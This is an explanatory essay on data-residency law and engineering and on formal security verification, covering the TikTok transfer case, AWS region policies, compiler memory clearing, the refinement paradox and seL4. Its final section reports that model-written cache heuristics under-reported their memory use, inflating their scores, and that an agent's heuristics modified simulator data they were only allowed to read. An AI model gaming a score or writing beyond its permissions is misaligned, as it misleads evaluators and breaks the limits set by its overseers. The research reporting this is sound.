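The regulator found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection. It did not find that any Chinese authority had obtained the data, and TikTok's head of digital rights swore that none had ever asked the company for it. The High Court upheld the finding in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate*, the court held that a regulator can establish a breach by identifying a gap in the company's assessment, without investigating the foreign law itself.

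This specification is unusual because a company can't comply just by building the right system. Two companies could run identical systems under identical foreign laws, and only the one with an adequate assessment would comply. In effect, the law defines acceptable pairs of a system and an argument for its safety. This seems reasonable when the property is hard to observe from outside, as secret government access is.

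The regulator fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million was for a privacy policy that didn't name China or mention the remote access. It also ordered TikTok to bring its processing into compliance within six months or suspend the transfers.

### The helpdesk in China

TikTok's statement about storage was also wrong. Its internal helpdesk, OnCall, ran on servers in China and had a free-text field for describing technical problems. Mulcahy says support agents sometimes included personal data in this field, and a small number of these cases involved European users. TikTok discovered the problem in February 2025 and moved the data out of China. The regulator says TikTok informed it in April, while Mulcahy says it was on 21 March.

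Personal data can leave a region even if the main databases stay there. A helpdesk's text fields accept whatever someone types, so if the helpdesk stores its tickets outside the region, personal data can end up there without breaking a rule that covers only databases. Similarly, passwords can end up unhashed in a log even if the database stores only hashes.

The regulator opened a second inquiry in July 2025 because its first decision had considered only remote access. The new inquiry covers whether the storage was lawful and whether TikTok met its duty to cooperate with the regulator, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers* (2025). McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* records an inspection at TikTok's offices as part of the inquiry. The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision yet.

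### Where the appeal stands

The regulator's orders have never taken effect. They were suspended temporarily at first, and in November 2025 Mulcahy suspended them until the end of the appeal. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that, among other conditions, he required TikTok to tell its users about the decision in clear language. The regulator challenged the suspension in the Supreme Court, which left it in place on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal and continued stay*. But the court also made such suspensions harder to get. Mondaq's *Raising The Bar* explains that a company that wants to suspend a regulatory decision with a general public impact must now show a strong case that is likely to succeed at trial.

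On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld both infringement findings but cancelled the orders because of two errors that might have affected them. The regulator had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and had failed to explain why TikTok's newer safeguards, which TikTok calls Project Clover, did not justify different orders. TikTok says these safeguards let staff in China open only its less confidential data, with identifying details replaced so that nobody can trace a record to a user. The regulator had answered that employees in China still read the data in plain text.

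By the end of June, the regulator was reconsidering the ban on transfers, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The High Court upheld the regulator's power to fine TikTok but left the amount for a separate judgment, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner [Administrative Fines]*, which Mulcahy delivered on 30 June. The €530 million fine, which the regulator set in 2025, may therefore not be final.

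### A policy that refuses requests

A court can ask whether a company's protection is "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, but a computer needs a simpler question. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, groups its data centres into regions, each with a code. Frankfurt is `eu-central-1` and Ireland is `eu-west-1`. A customer with many AWS accounts can group them into an organisation and attach a service control policy, which limits what users and programs in those accounts may do. AWS's *General examples* includes a policy that denies requests outside these two regions. A shortened version looks like this:

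```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyOutsideEU",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "NotAction": ["iam:*", "organizations:*", "route53:*",
                  "cloudfront:*", "support:*"],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": {
        "aws:RequestedRegion": ["eu-central-1", "eu-west-1"]
      },
      "ArnNotLike": {
        "aws:PrincipalARN": ["arn:aws:iam::*:role/RegionAdmin"]
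      }
    }
  }]
}
```

- `Version` identifies the version of the policy language. AWS has used this date since 2012, and it has nothing to do with when the customer wrote the policy.
- `Statement` contains the rules. There is only one here.
- `Sid` is a label for human readers.
- `Effect` is `Deny`, which overrides any permission that the customer grants elsewhere.
- `NotAction` lists exceptions. The rule applies to every action except those of the five services named, and the asterisk stands for all actions of a service.
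- `Resource` is `*`, so the rule applies to every database, file or server that a request might concern.
- `StringNotEquals` is true if the region that receives the request is neither Frankfurt nor Ireland.
- `ArnNotLike` is true if the caller does not have the role `RegionAdmin`, which this company reserves for a few administrators.

AWS denies a request only if both conditions are true and the action is not on the list of exceptions. Writing *G* for the exempt actions, *R* for the permitted regions and *A* for the exempt callers:

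denied(*q*) ⇔ action(*q*) ∉ *G* and region(*q*) ∉ *R* and caller(*q*) ∉ *A*

The stacked negatives are easy to misread. An answer on AWS's community forum, *SCP policy with negative condition*, says `NotAction` specifies "the actions that are not allowed", but its next sentence correctly treats them as exceptions. A reader who believed the first sentence would think the policy bans the services it exempts.

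The exceptions exist because some AWS services have no regional controls. IAM manages users and permissions, Route 53 manages domain names, CloudFront delivers web pages from servers near the visitor, and Support handles requests for help. Customers everywhere manage these four services through a single address in Virginia, so AWS treats every such request as a request to Virginia. AWS advises customers not to deny these services. Without the exemption, an administrator in Dublin could not create a role for a server in Frankfurt.

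But the exemption also lets some data leave the region. CloudFront can keep copies of web pages in cities around the world, and if the company configures it carelessly, those pages may include customers' account pages. A support request can contain anything an employee pastes into it, as happened with TikTok's helpdesk. AWS acknowledges in its documentation for a managed version of the policy that some global services are exempt from data residency controls.

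The policy also has gaps that its text does not show. According to Towards the Cloud, it does not apply to the organisation's management account or to service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. AWS's *Service control policy examples* calls such policies "coarse-grained guardrails".

### Following one record

Suppose the company adopts this policy, and Alice then enters a new home address. Her record passes through five places.

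1. **Database: governed at creation.** AWS refuses to create a database in Virginia, so Alice's record goes to one in Frankfurt. After that, the login service reads and writes it over a direct connection to the database, and AWS does not normally check that traffic against the policy.
2. **Backup: partly governed.** AWS refuses a request to create backup storage in Virginia. But an engineer can tell a storage bucket in Frankfurt to copy its contents automatically to an existing bucket elsewhere, perhaps one that is older than the policy or belongs to another company. That instruction goes to Frankfurt, so the policy permits it. The condition tests which region receives a request, and the request may have effects in other regions. AWS warns that its region control inherits the limits of this condition.
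3. **Log: governed only inside AWS.** If the service logs Alice's email address with AWS's own logging service, the policy keeps that log in the two permitted regions. If it sends the entry to an outside logging company over the internet, AWS sees ordinary network traffic and does not apply the policy.
4. **Support tool: not governed.** A support agent in Manila opens Alice's record through the company's website. The website's server is in Frankfurt and fetches the record from Frankfurt, so every request to AWS complies. The agent's location does not appear in the policy at all. This is TikTok's arrangement on a small scale.
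5. **Model call: depends on the provider.** The support tool sends Alice's complaint to a language model for a summary. If it uses an outside provider's service, the policy does not apply. If it uses Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, the policy does apply, and it may block the call unexpectedly.

Classmethod's *If you're using Bedrock in a Control Tower environment* describes such a block. A user who wanted a summary called a Claude model through Bedrock and got an error because a policy had denied access to Ohio. The policy was working as intended, but the user had not chosen Ohio. Bedrock can spread requests over several regions to handle more traffic, and with its global setting the customer cannot choose the destination.

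The policy reliably keeps only the first of the five copies in Europe, and it doesn't restrict who reads that copy. The company could close some of the gaps by requiring all outgoing traffic to pass through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. That would cover the logging company and the outside model provider, but not the agent in Manila. Like Facebook's redactor, the proxy works only if no component can bypass it, which is again a requirement about the system's structure.

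### What staying in the region costs

The AWS policy restricts where programmers can run code and store data, but leaves them nearly all their freedom within the permitted regions. They can use any language, database and code layout, and they don't need to change code that already runs in Frankfurt or Ireland.

The first drawback is slower access for distant customers. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Singapore is roughly 10,000 kilometres from Frankfurt. A customer in Singapore waits at least 100 milliseconds for each request and reply from a database in Frankfurt, and a page that needs five of these in a row takes at least half a second. A company with mostly European customers will hardly notice the delay, but one with customers everywhere may need separate databases for separate regions.

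The effect on resilience depends on how narrowly the company draws the boundary. With both Frankfurt and Ireland permitted, it can keep its database in one and a copy in the other, and switch to the copy if the first region fails. If it permitted only Germany, it would lose that option within AWS's ordinary regions. Keeping the data in Europe does not remove the dependence on Virginia. During an outage in Virginia on 20 October 2025, AWS warned that global features relying on that region, such as updates to IAM, might also be having problems. A company whose data was all in Frankfurt could still have been unable to change its permissions that day.

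Restricting who can read the data has a different cost, because it affects where people work. TikTok estimated that removing access from staff in China would reduce its European profits by $1.7 billion over three years and cost related companies another $3.1 billion in personnel. It said it would have to move thousands of jobs out of China and would not return to full capacity until 2029. The regulator's financial witness questioned how TikTok calculated these figures. Mulcahy accepted that the costs would probably be very significant and did not have to settle the exact amount.

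### Labels that travel with the data

The region policy does not track Alice's record because it checks requests without examining their contents. Meta's Policy Zones, which the company described publicly in 2024, attach the rule to the data instead. Meta built them to limit the purposes for which its programs use data, but the same method could enforce a rule about regions.

An engineer would label the column of customer addresses "EU only". When a program reads from that column, the system marks the program as handling labelled data. If the program then tries to write to a table or log without a compatible label, the system records a violation or blocks the write. Meta starts a new rule in a mode that only records violations, so that engineers can fix the programs that break the rule before the system starts blocking their writes.

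With labels, trying to write the log entry containing Alice's email address to an unlabelled log would be a violation, even if the log were in Frankfurt. The automatic backup would also be a violation if the destination bucket could not carry the label. The system would need to know the agent's location to restrict the support tool. It could block the call to an outside model provider, but once it let the data through, the label would have no effect on the provider's machines.

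This is taint analysis performed while the program runs, and it has a similar problem with false alarms. A program that reads a million addresses and outputs only their count has still handled labelled data, so someone must decide that the count is safe to release. Programmers can place computation wherever the labels allow, but every database, queue and logging tool in the path has to support the labels. Meta could build this support because it runs most of its own infrastructure, but a small company that rents services from a dozen suppliers could not, and would have to give up any service that drops the labels. Checking each labelled read and write also takes computing time, which adds some delay even when all the machines are in one building.

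### A provider's contractual boundary

Most companies buy their software and cannot label the data inside it. Microsoft instead promises its European customers that it will store and process their data in the EU and the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). This commitment, called the EU Data Boundary, covers Microsoft 365 and most of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The last stage, completed in February 2025, added the data that customers provide when they ask for technical support, which is the kind of data that ended up in TikTok's helpdesk.

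Microsoft also publishes a list of exceptions. Its staff outside Europe may remotely access data on European systems when needed to keep a service running. Its security teams may transfer data to investigate attacks across several regions. Some directory information leaves Europe so that users can sign in from anywhere, and customers can cause transfers themselves, for example by opening their email while travelling outside Europe. The first exception allows the same kind of access that the Irish regulator treated as a transfer in TikTok's case. Such access can still be lawful, since the GDPR permits transfers under certain conditions, but the service does not meet the requirements of a customer who wanted to prevent all access from outside Europe.

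The boundary also does not satisfy the jurisdiction reading. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, and added that such a transfer had never happened.

In exchange for this weaker assurance, the customer can build whatever it likes on the covered services without labelling data or writing a policy, and Microsoft handles backups and failover within Europe. But the customer can't check most of the promise itself, so it relies on audits and Microsoft's own account of where the data goes. If Microsoft breaks the promise, the customer can complain or sue only after the data has left the region.

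The boundary also limits which services a customer can use. When Microsoft added Anthropic's language models to its Copilot assistant for businesses, it excluded them from the EU Data Boundary and initially left them switched off for customers in the EU. If an administrator switched them on, the boundary's promise did not cover requests sent to those models.

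## Correct implementations that leak secrets: optimising compilers and the seL4 kernel

A password that never reaches a log or leaves the region can still stay behind in the memory of the server that checked it. Careful programmers therefore overwrite a password as soon as they have finished with it. In C, the login function might do this just before it returns:

```c
int login(const char *user) {
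    char pw[64];
    read_password(pw, sizeof pw);
    int ok = verify(user, pw);
    memset(pw, 0, sizeof pw);
    return ok;
}
```

The call to `memset` fills the 64 bytes of `pw` with zeros. With optimisation on, compilers such as GCC and Clang usually delete this call, so the password stays in memory until another function reuses the space. Until then, it can end up in a crash dump, or a bug that sends too much memory can leak it over the network.

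### Why the compiler may delete the overwrite

The variable `pw` ceases to exist when `login` returns, so no valid C statement can read it afterwards. Compiler writers use the term "dead store" for a write that nothing later reads. Compilers remove dead stores because each one takes time and ordinary code contains many, for example when a function fills a buffer with zeros and then immediately fills it with data.

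The C standard allows this because it requires a compiled program to match its source code only in observable behaviour, which consists of the data the program writes to files, its exchanges with a user, and its accesses to variables marked `volatile`. The programmer wrote the `memset` to protect against an attacker who reads the server's memory, but the standard does not count the contents of memory as observable behaviour.

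In *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) named the problem that arises when an optimisation preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee in the source code. They show that several standard optimisations do this even though researchers had formally proved them correct. They attribute the gap to proof techniques that model the state of the program but not the state of the underlying machine.

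"The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization" describes three kinds of leak. One is data left in memory. Another comes from undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the C standard sets no requirements. Signed integer overflow is one example, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. If a programmer writes `if (i + 10 < i) return err;` to catch an overflow, the compiler can delete the check, because the condition could be true only after an overflow. The third kind involves side channels such as running time. A programmer may write a password comparison that always takes equally long, and an optimiser may replace it with a faster one whose running time varies.

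People disagree about whether these are bugs. According to *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), compiler developers expect users to know and follow the language definition, while users may assume that a secure source program stays secure. The developers are right about the `memset` under the definition of C, but the programmer's only mistake was to ask for something that programmers cannot express in C as defined.

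### Keeping the overwrite

Programmers have found several ways to stop the deletion. They can write the zeros through a pointer marked `volatile`. Compilers preserve such writes in practice, although older versions of the standard guaranteed this only for variables that were themselves declared `volatile`. Programmers can also put the clearing function in a separate file, where the compiler cannot detect that the result is unused, but this may fail if the linker optimises all the files together. Some systems supply a function for this, such as `SecureZeroMemory` on Windows and `explicit_bzero` on OpenBSD and Linux, but code that uses these functions does not compile everywhere.

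In *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, Yang and colleagues (2017) surveyed such techniques and found that some can fail. They also examined eleven open-source security projects whose developers knew about the problem. Four used a flawed clearing technique, and another four did not use their clearing function consistently.

C23, the current version of the standard, adds `memset_explicit`, which takes the same arguments as `memset`. Its stated purpose is to make sensitive information inaccessible, and a footnote adds that the compiler is meant to always perform the write, whatever optimisations it applies. The standard rarely states a purpose, but the committee could hardly have expressed this requirement in terms of observable behaviour, which does not cover memory that the program has finished with.

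`memset_explicit` clears only the bytes it is given. If `verify` made its own copy of the password, or the compiled code temporarily stored part of it elsewhere in memory, that copy remains. "No password stays in memory after a login" is therefore a stronger requirement than "every login calls `memset_explicit`", and checking it requires examining the compiled program or its memory.

A compiler could also check each deletion for leaks before making it. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) show that this is much harder than checking that the deletion is correct. Checking correctness takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the program. Deciding whether the deletion adds a leak is PSPACE-hard for programs with finitely many states, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. For programs in general, the problem is undecidable.

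This is difficult because deleting a write adds a leak only if the variable holds a secret at that point, the attacker sees the memory before something else overwrites it, and the program's ordinary output has not already revealed the secret. These conditions depend on what the program can do across all its runs. Deng and Namjoshi give a polynomial-time algorithm that never adds a leak, but it is approximate, so it keeps some writes that the compiler could safely have deleted. They also show that several other optimisations are secure whenever they are correct.

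### The refinement paradox

C leaves the value of a new local variable open until the program writes to it. If the compiler has deleted the code that overwrites the last user's password, the variable may contain that password. Leaks of this sort can occur wherever a specification leaves open a value that somebody can see.

Cock (2012), in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL*, gives a very small example. A secret bit *h* is hidden, and a variable *l* is visible to everyone. The specification is:

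*h* := secret; (*l* := 0 ⊓ *l* := 1)

The symbol ⊓ means that the implementer may choose either side, for any reason. One implementation replaces the choice with *l* := *h*.

| Secret *h* | *l* under the specification | *l* under the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The implementation is a valid refinement because the specification allows every result it produces. It also reveals the secret to anyone who reads *l*. Under the specification, a reader who sees *l* = 0 learns nothing about *h*, since either value of *h* could have led to that result.

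There are four ways to compute *l* from *h* alone. Setting *l* to 0 or 1 is safe, but copying or inverting *h* reveals the secret. The safe proportion shrinks quickly as the variables get larger. If *h* and *l* are bytes, with 256 possible values each, there are 256²⁵⁶ ways to compute *l* from *h*, and only the 256 that always give the same answer reveal nothing.

Safety properties do not have this problem, because each trace satisfies or violates them on its own. When a system has open choices, noninterference requires that whatever an observer sees with one secret could also have happened with every other secret, so for each trace, certain other traces must exist. In the example, the trace with *h* = 0 and *l* = 0 requires another with *h* = 1 and *l* = 0. The implementation keeps the first trace and drops the second.

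Jeremy Jacob pointed out in *On the Derivation of Secure Components* (1989) that ordinary refinement can lose security in this way, a problem known as the "refinement paradox". Carroll Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* (2009) develops a form of refinement that avoids the loss.

Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, show how a malicious developer could exploit the choices a specification leaves open. They use the B method, in which engineers turn a specification into a program through steps that they prove correct. Their specification of a login manager includes an operation that returns the list of accounts in any order. The malicious version sorts the list forwards if the administrator's password comes before a guess supplied by the developer, and backwards otherwise. By choosing each guess to halve the range of possible passwords, the developer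 can find a random password of eight printable characters in at most 53 calls. The program has no programming errors, and the proof that it meets the specification is valid.

Requiring alphabetical order would close this channel, though Jaeger and Hardin consider it an indirect and impractical way to ask for confidentiality. They also try a more direct condition: the returned list may depend only on the set of accounts. The developer can still leak information about the password by making the operation wait for 10 or 20 time units, depending on the password.

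Another of their examples qualifies the claim that refinement preserves safety properties. An airlock has two doors, and its specification requires that they are never both open. In B, this condition must hold between operations but may fail during one. A developer can therefore prove that an operation meets the specification even if it opens the first door, opens the second for a while, and locks the second again before finishing. Refinement preserves safety only at the moments when the method requires the condition to hold, but a person in the airlock is also at risk during the operation, while both doors are open.

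### Whether this is really a paradox

Jaeger and Hardin suggest that "paradox" may be an overstatement. They argue that refinement treats programs as black boxes and compares their inputs and outputs, whereas confidentiality restricts how a program arrives at its output. Refinement is also meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, and does not guarantee that properties of the specification itself will be preserved. The secrecy of *h* was a property of the specification as a whole, and no line in it stated that property.

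This seems right about what refinement guarantees, but the claim that confidentiality concerns the inside of the program is less convincing. Anyone can expose *l* := *h* from outside by running the program once with each value of *h* and comparing the results. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, call noninterference the classic security property that constrains only external behaviour. Ordinary refinement also concerns external behaviour, but it doesn't involve comparing one run with another.

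Cock concludes, more practically, that the original specification was already insecure. Because the implementer may choose for any reason, the program might set *l* equal to *h* on any run. An engineer should therefore formalise security so that the proof fails for the specification, before anybody writes an implementation. The difficulty is that people often leave choices open without meaning that they may depend on a secret such as the administrator's password, and a large specification can contain many such choices.

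### The proofs about seL4

The best-known attempt to deal with this problem in a working system is the work on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which program runs and which memory each program can use, so a leak in the kernel can break the separation between all the programs that run on it.

In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C refine an abstract specification of its behaviour, meaning that the specification allows everything the C code does. The kernel therefore never crashes or writes past the end of a buffer, provided that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly work as assumed. The project took about 20 person-years, including building its proof tools.

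Klein, several of the same colleagues, and others then proved that seL4 enforces integrity, meaning that a program can change only the data it has permission to change. A single run is enough to show a violation of this rule, so they could prove it for the abstract specification and use refinement to show that it also holds for the C code.

Confidentiality could not be proved the same way, because the abstract specification left open some choices that programs could observe. When several threads (separate strands of execution) were ready to run, the specification let the scheduler pick any of them. Suppose one customer has two ready threads, A and B, and another customer's program holds a secret bit. A kernel that runs A first when the bit is 0 and B first when it is 1 would satisfy the specification, but the two threads could work out the bit from the order in which they ran. Nobody had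 written such a kernel, but a proof that relied only on the specification could not rule it out.

Murray and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from general purpose to a proof of information flow enforcement*, dealt with this by removing every open choice that a program could observe. They had to specify at least these:

- the order in which ready threads run
- the points at which the kernel interrupts a long operation to deal with something more urgent
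- the order in which the kernel keeps, and later deletes, permissions that programs have derived from one another

They also replaced the kernel's scheduler. Under the old one, whether a program was busy or idle could affect when other programs ran. The new one gives each partition, or isolated group of programs, fixed turns in a fixed order, whatever its programs are doing. With these changes, Murray and colleagues could prove noninterference for the abstract specification and extend it to the C code by refinement. This property allows the flows of information that the system's policy permits and excludes all others.

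The confidentiality proof took between four and five person-years, on top of the earlier work. It also made the specification more restrictive, so a developer who wants a different thread order must now change the specification and repair the proofs, even if the new order is just as secure. Fixed turns also waste processor time, because an idle partition keeps its turn while others wait.

The result holds only if an administrator sets up the system so that permissions match the intended policy from the start and devices cannot interrupt programs. A program that needs data from a device therefore has to check the device repeatedly. The result also still depends on the earlier assumptions about the compiler, hardware, start-up code and assembly.

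The proof also leaves out timing. It covers information that passes through stored data a program can read, but a program may learn more by measuring how long something takes. Cock measured the standard C function for comparing strings and found that its running time depended on how many characters a guess shared with the start of the secret. An attacker can therefore guess one character at a time. A password of eight lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities, but finding it this way takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 different guesses, each repeated many times because the measurements are noisy.

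On seL4, a program in one partition could similarly find out which parts of the processor's cache another partition had used, because memory that is still in the cache is faster to read. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of the kernel that divides shared hardware such as the cache between partitions, or clears it when switching between them. These measures reduce performance somewhat, and on some processors the kernel did not have enough control over the hardware to prevent every leak.

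### Removing choices or making them random

In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) follow seL4 in excluding choices that an observer can see. They prove security one step at a time, using a condition called step consistency. It requires that the same action, taken from two states that look the same to an observer, lead to states that also look the same to the observer. If the program taking the action may send information to the observer, the requirement applies only when the two starting states also look the same to that program.

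This condition implicitly rules out visible choices. If both starting states are the same state *s*, they look the same to every observer, so any two results that an action can produce from *s* must also look the same to every observer. The specification of *l* fails this condition because the values 0 and 1 look different.

Sun and colleagues argue that this restriction hardly matters in practice, citing successful proofs for seL4, two other kernels and an aviation standard. These cases are favourable, though, because designers of isolated partitions for aircraft often want a fixed schedule anyway. The operator of a large web service instead wants the freedom to send each request to whichever server is least busy.

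A specification can also make a choice random instead of leaving it to the implementer. Cock replaces "either 0 or 1" with a fair coin toss that determines *l*. In pGCL, the logic he uses, refinement may replace an open choice but may not remove a random one. This rules out *l* := *h*, but also *l* := 0, which would have been safe. The implementer must now supply a source of random numbers that is independent of the secret.

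### Refinement that preserves ignorance

Morgan leaves the choice in the specification and makes refinement stricter. His method adds a set called the shadow to each state. The shadow contains every value the secret could still have, given what an observer has seen. A refinement may enlarge the shadow but never shrink it.

After Cock's specification runs, the shadow of *h* is {0, 1} whatever the value of *l*. After *l* := *h*, the shadow is {0} for an observer who sees *l* = 0, so Morgan's rule rejects this implementation. It accepts *l* := 0 and *l* := 1, which leave the shadow unchanged, so the implementer can still choose how to set *l* as long as the choice reveals nothing new about *h*.

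Some familiar simplifications stop working under Morgan's approach because he assumes that observers remember every value a visible variable has held. Setting *l* to *h* and then to 0 reveals *h*, so it is less secure than just setting *l* to 0, although both programs end in the same state. Anyone refining a program this way has to track what observers know at each step as well as what the program computes.

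Intermediate values matter even more when several processors work at once. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a function that sends messages between threads. An insecure version adds one to a counter of attempted messages, then checks whether the sender has permission, and subtracts one if not. A forbidden attempt has no net effect, but a thread on another processor can read the counter before the subtraction and learn that somebody tried to send. Refinement methods built for a single processor do not detect this leak because they compare only the states before and after the whole function, much as B does with the airlock.

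Earlier researchers had extended refinement to several processors by requiring every visible change in the implementation to match some visible change in the specification. Sun and colleagues show that this requirement is too weak when a policy permits some flows and forbids others. Suppose thread 2 may send messages to thread 3 but thread 1 may not. If a faulty permission check lets thread 1 send one anyway, the implementation can still meet the requirement, because a permitted message from thread 2 in the specification has the same effect on thread 3.

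Their own method closes the gap by requiring each step of the implementation either to be unnoticeable to any observer or to correspond to a particular step by the same thread in the specification. Two states of the implementation must also look alike to an observer exactly when the matching states of the specification do. The forbidden message then has no permitted counterpart, so the proof fails.

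Sun and colleagues applied the method to the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems that run several isolated applications on one computer. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) had already reported six ways to leak information in the single-core standard and three kernels based on it. Sun and colleagues found that two known leaks in the single-core standard remained in the multicore one.

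One of the two leaks involves full message queues. Suppose application A may send messages to application B, but B may not send any back. The standard requires the system to tell A when B's queue is full. B can therefore signal a 1 by leaving its queue full and a 0 by reading a message, and A finds out which by trying to send. Because the leak is in the standard, every faithful implementation has it too.

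Sun and colleagues removed the leak by silently discarding messages when the queue is full. However, the sender then loses an error report it might need, which seems a serious drawback in an aircraft. Anyone who adopts the repair has to make sure in some other way that important messages get through, for instance by using queues large enough never to fill up.

The extra proof work was small. For ARINC 653, only 48 of the 953 lines of proof input checked the additional security conditions, and the work took four weeks. A second case, a sealed-bid auction, took three weeks, with 46 such lines out of 719. Both models were only a few hundred lines long, and the researchers had translated the ARINC 653 model by hand from the standard, so these figures are a poor guide to how much work it would take to verify a complete kernel in C. The method does not cover timing. Its basic model also assumes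 that secrets never influence which thread runs next, which the builders of a real system would have to establish separately.

### Comparing a system with an ideal one

Cryptographers have long specified security by describing an ideal system, which is simple enough to be obviously acceptable, and showing that attackers can do no more harm to the real one. Kanniwadi and Myers apply this approach to programming languages. A real system *s*ᵣ emulates an ideal system *s*ᵢ if every attack on the real system has an equivalent attack on the ideal one:

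∀*A*ᵣ ∃*A*ᵢ : ⟦*s*ᵣ | *A*ᵣ⟧ ≈ ⟦*s*ᵢ | *A*ᵢ⟧

*A*ᵣ and *A*ᵢ are the attackers. The double brackets stand for the whole behaviour of a system running alongside an attacker, including the system's ordinary outputs and whatever the attacker reveals. The sign ≈ means that the two behaviours match for every initial input, ignoring silent steps.

For Cock's example, the ideal system could let the attacker choose whether *l* is 0 or 1, without showing the attacker *h*. If the real program sets *l* to 0, the ideal attacker chooses 0 and the behaviours match. If the real program sets *l* to *h*, the ideal attacker would always have to choose the value of *h*, which is impossible without seeing it, so this program does not emulate the ideal system. The implementer can still set *l* to either value, as long as the choice does not depend on the secret. Kanniwadi and Myers likewise interpret open choices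 in ordinary specifications as an adversary's influence.

An ideal system can also allow exceptions to secrecy. For example, an ideal login service would let an attacker submit a guess and learn whether it was right, but reveal nothing else about the password. A real service whose log records only the outcomes passes this test, because the ideal attacker can reconstruct the log from the answers. The service fails if its log also records the length of each password, because the ideal attacker cannot reconstruct that log.

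The approach can express requirements that combine secrecy with protection against tampering. In a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob, Bob may be able to set his bid to "Alice's bid plus one" without being able to read hers, and so win by the smallest possible margin. An auction has to reveal who won, so it cannot satisfy noninterference. Kanniwadi and Myers instead require that an attacker who can use hidden data in this way gains nothing over an attacker who has to supply a bid outright.

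To enforce such requirements, they designed a type system for a small programming language. It rejects any program that could release secrets, or let untrusted data become trusted, anywhere other than at points the programmer has marked. They proved the type system sound in about 5,000 lines of code for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. They wrote all the theorems and lemmas by hand, and Anthropic's model Claude helped prove a few minor lemmas. A mistake by Claude in those proofs would do no harm because Rocq rejects invalid proofs, but Rocq cannot check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant.

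This approach requires writing the ideal system and deciding what its attackers can do, which is more work than listing properties. The type system's guarantee also ignores information leaked by whether a program finishes. As a result, emulation is not transitive. If one system emulates a second and the second emulates a third, the first does not necessarily emulate the third. Programmers who refine a design in several steps need transitivity. Kanniwadi and Myers say the usual solution is to assume that all programs finish.

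Whether the deleted `memset` counts as a leak also depends on the choice of attacker. If real attackers can see only the login service's answers and its log, a service without the overwrite emulates the ideal one just as well as a service with it. The deletion breaks the emulation only if the specification includes an attacker who can read the server's memory after `login` returns.

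## Generated operating-system code in Vulcan and SysSpec

The seL4 proofs took more than twenty person-years for about 8,700 lines of C. A language model can now write a file system half that size in minutes or tens of minutes, so anyone who wants to run such code needs a reason to trust it that takes less work to establish.

Two research groups divided the work between people and models in opposite ways. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) let a model search freely for a good decision rule but make it write the rule in a tiny language in which certain failures are impossible. In *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) let the model write ordinary C but tell it what each function must do, how the parts connect and, for some functions, which algorithm to use.

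### What went wrong without restrictions

Vulcan generates heuristics, which are rules of thumb for sharing out a scarce resource. For example, a cache keeps copies of some objects in fast storage, and when it is full, a heuristic chooses which object to evict. The best heuristic depends on the workload. Dwivedula and colleagues ran 17 eviction algorithms on 106 recordings of storage traffic, and none was best on even half of them. They therefore want a model to write a new heuristic for each workload, which would produce far more code than people could review.

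Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote eviction heuristics without restrictions for a cache simulator. In one experiment, some heuristics reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per object but used up to 40. The simulator then admitted more objects than the cache could hold, which inflated the scores. In another, four of the ten heuristics written by a coding agent changed simulator data they were only allowed to read. One freed the same memory twice, which can crash a program. The tests missed this bug because they never called the function that contained it.

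Next they tried a narrower task, in which the model only chose among eight objects shortlisted by an older algorithm. This caused no safety violations but barely improved on the older algorithm. When that algorithm was LRU, which evicts the least recently used object, the best result reduced cache misses by 0.05% to 7.76% compared with evicting the oldest object. Plain LRU reduced them by 0.04% to 7.53%.

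### What Anvil leaves out

In Vulcan, developers write all the code that interacts with the rest of the system, including the code that decides when the heuristic runs, collects the measurements and carries out the decision. The model writes a single function, which is either a VALUE or a RANK function. A VALUE function computes a number, such as how many servers to run. A RANK function scores each candidate, and the system acts on the highest or lowest score.

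The model writes this function in Anvil, which has numbers, arithmetic, conditions, loops with a fixed limit and some mathematical functions. Every well-formed Anvil program has three properties because of the features the language lacks.

| Property | What it rules out | What Anvil omits |
|---|---|---|
| memory safety | access outside the program's data, use of freed memory, freeing memory twice | pointers and arrays |
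| leak freedom | memory use that grows without limit | requests for memory at run time, data kept between calls |
| termination | calls that never end | recursion, loops without a limit |

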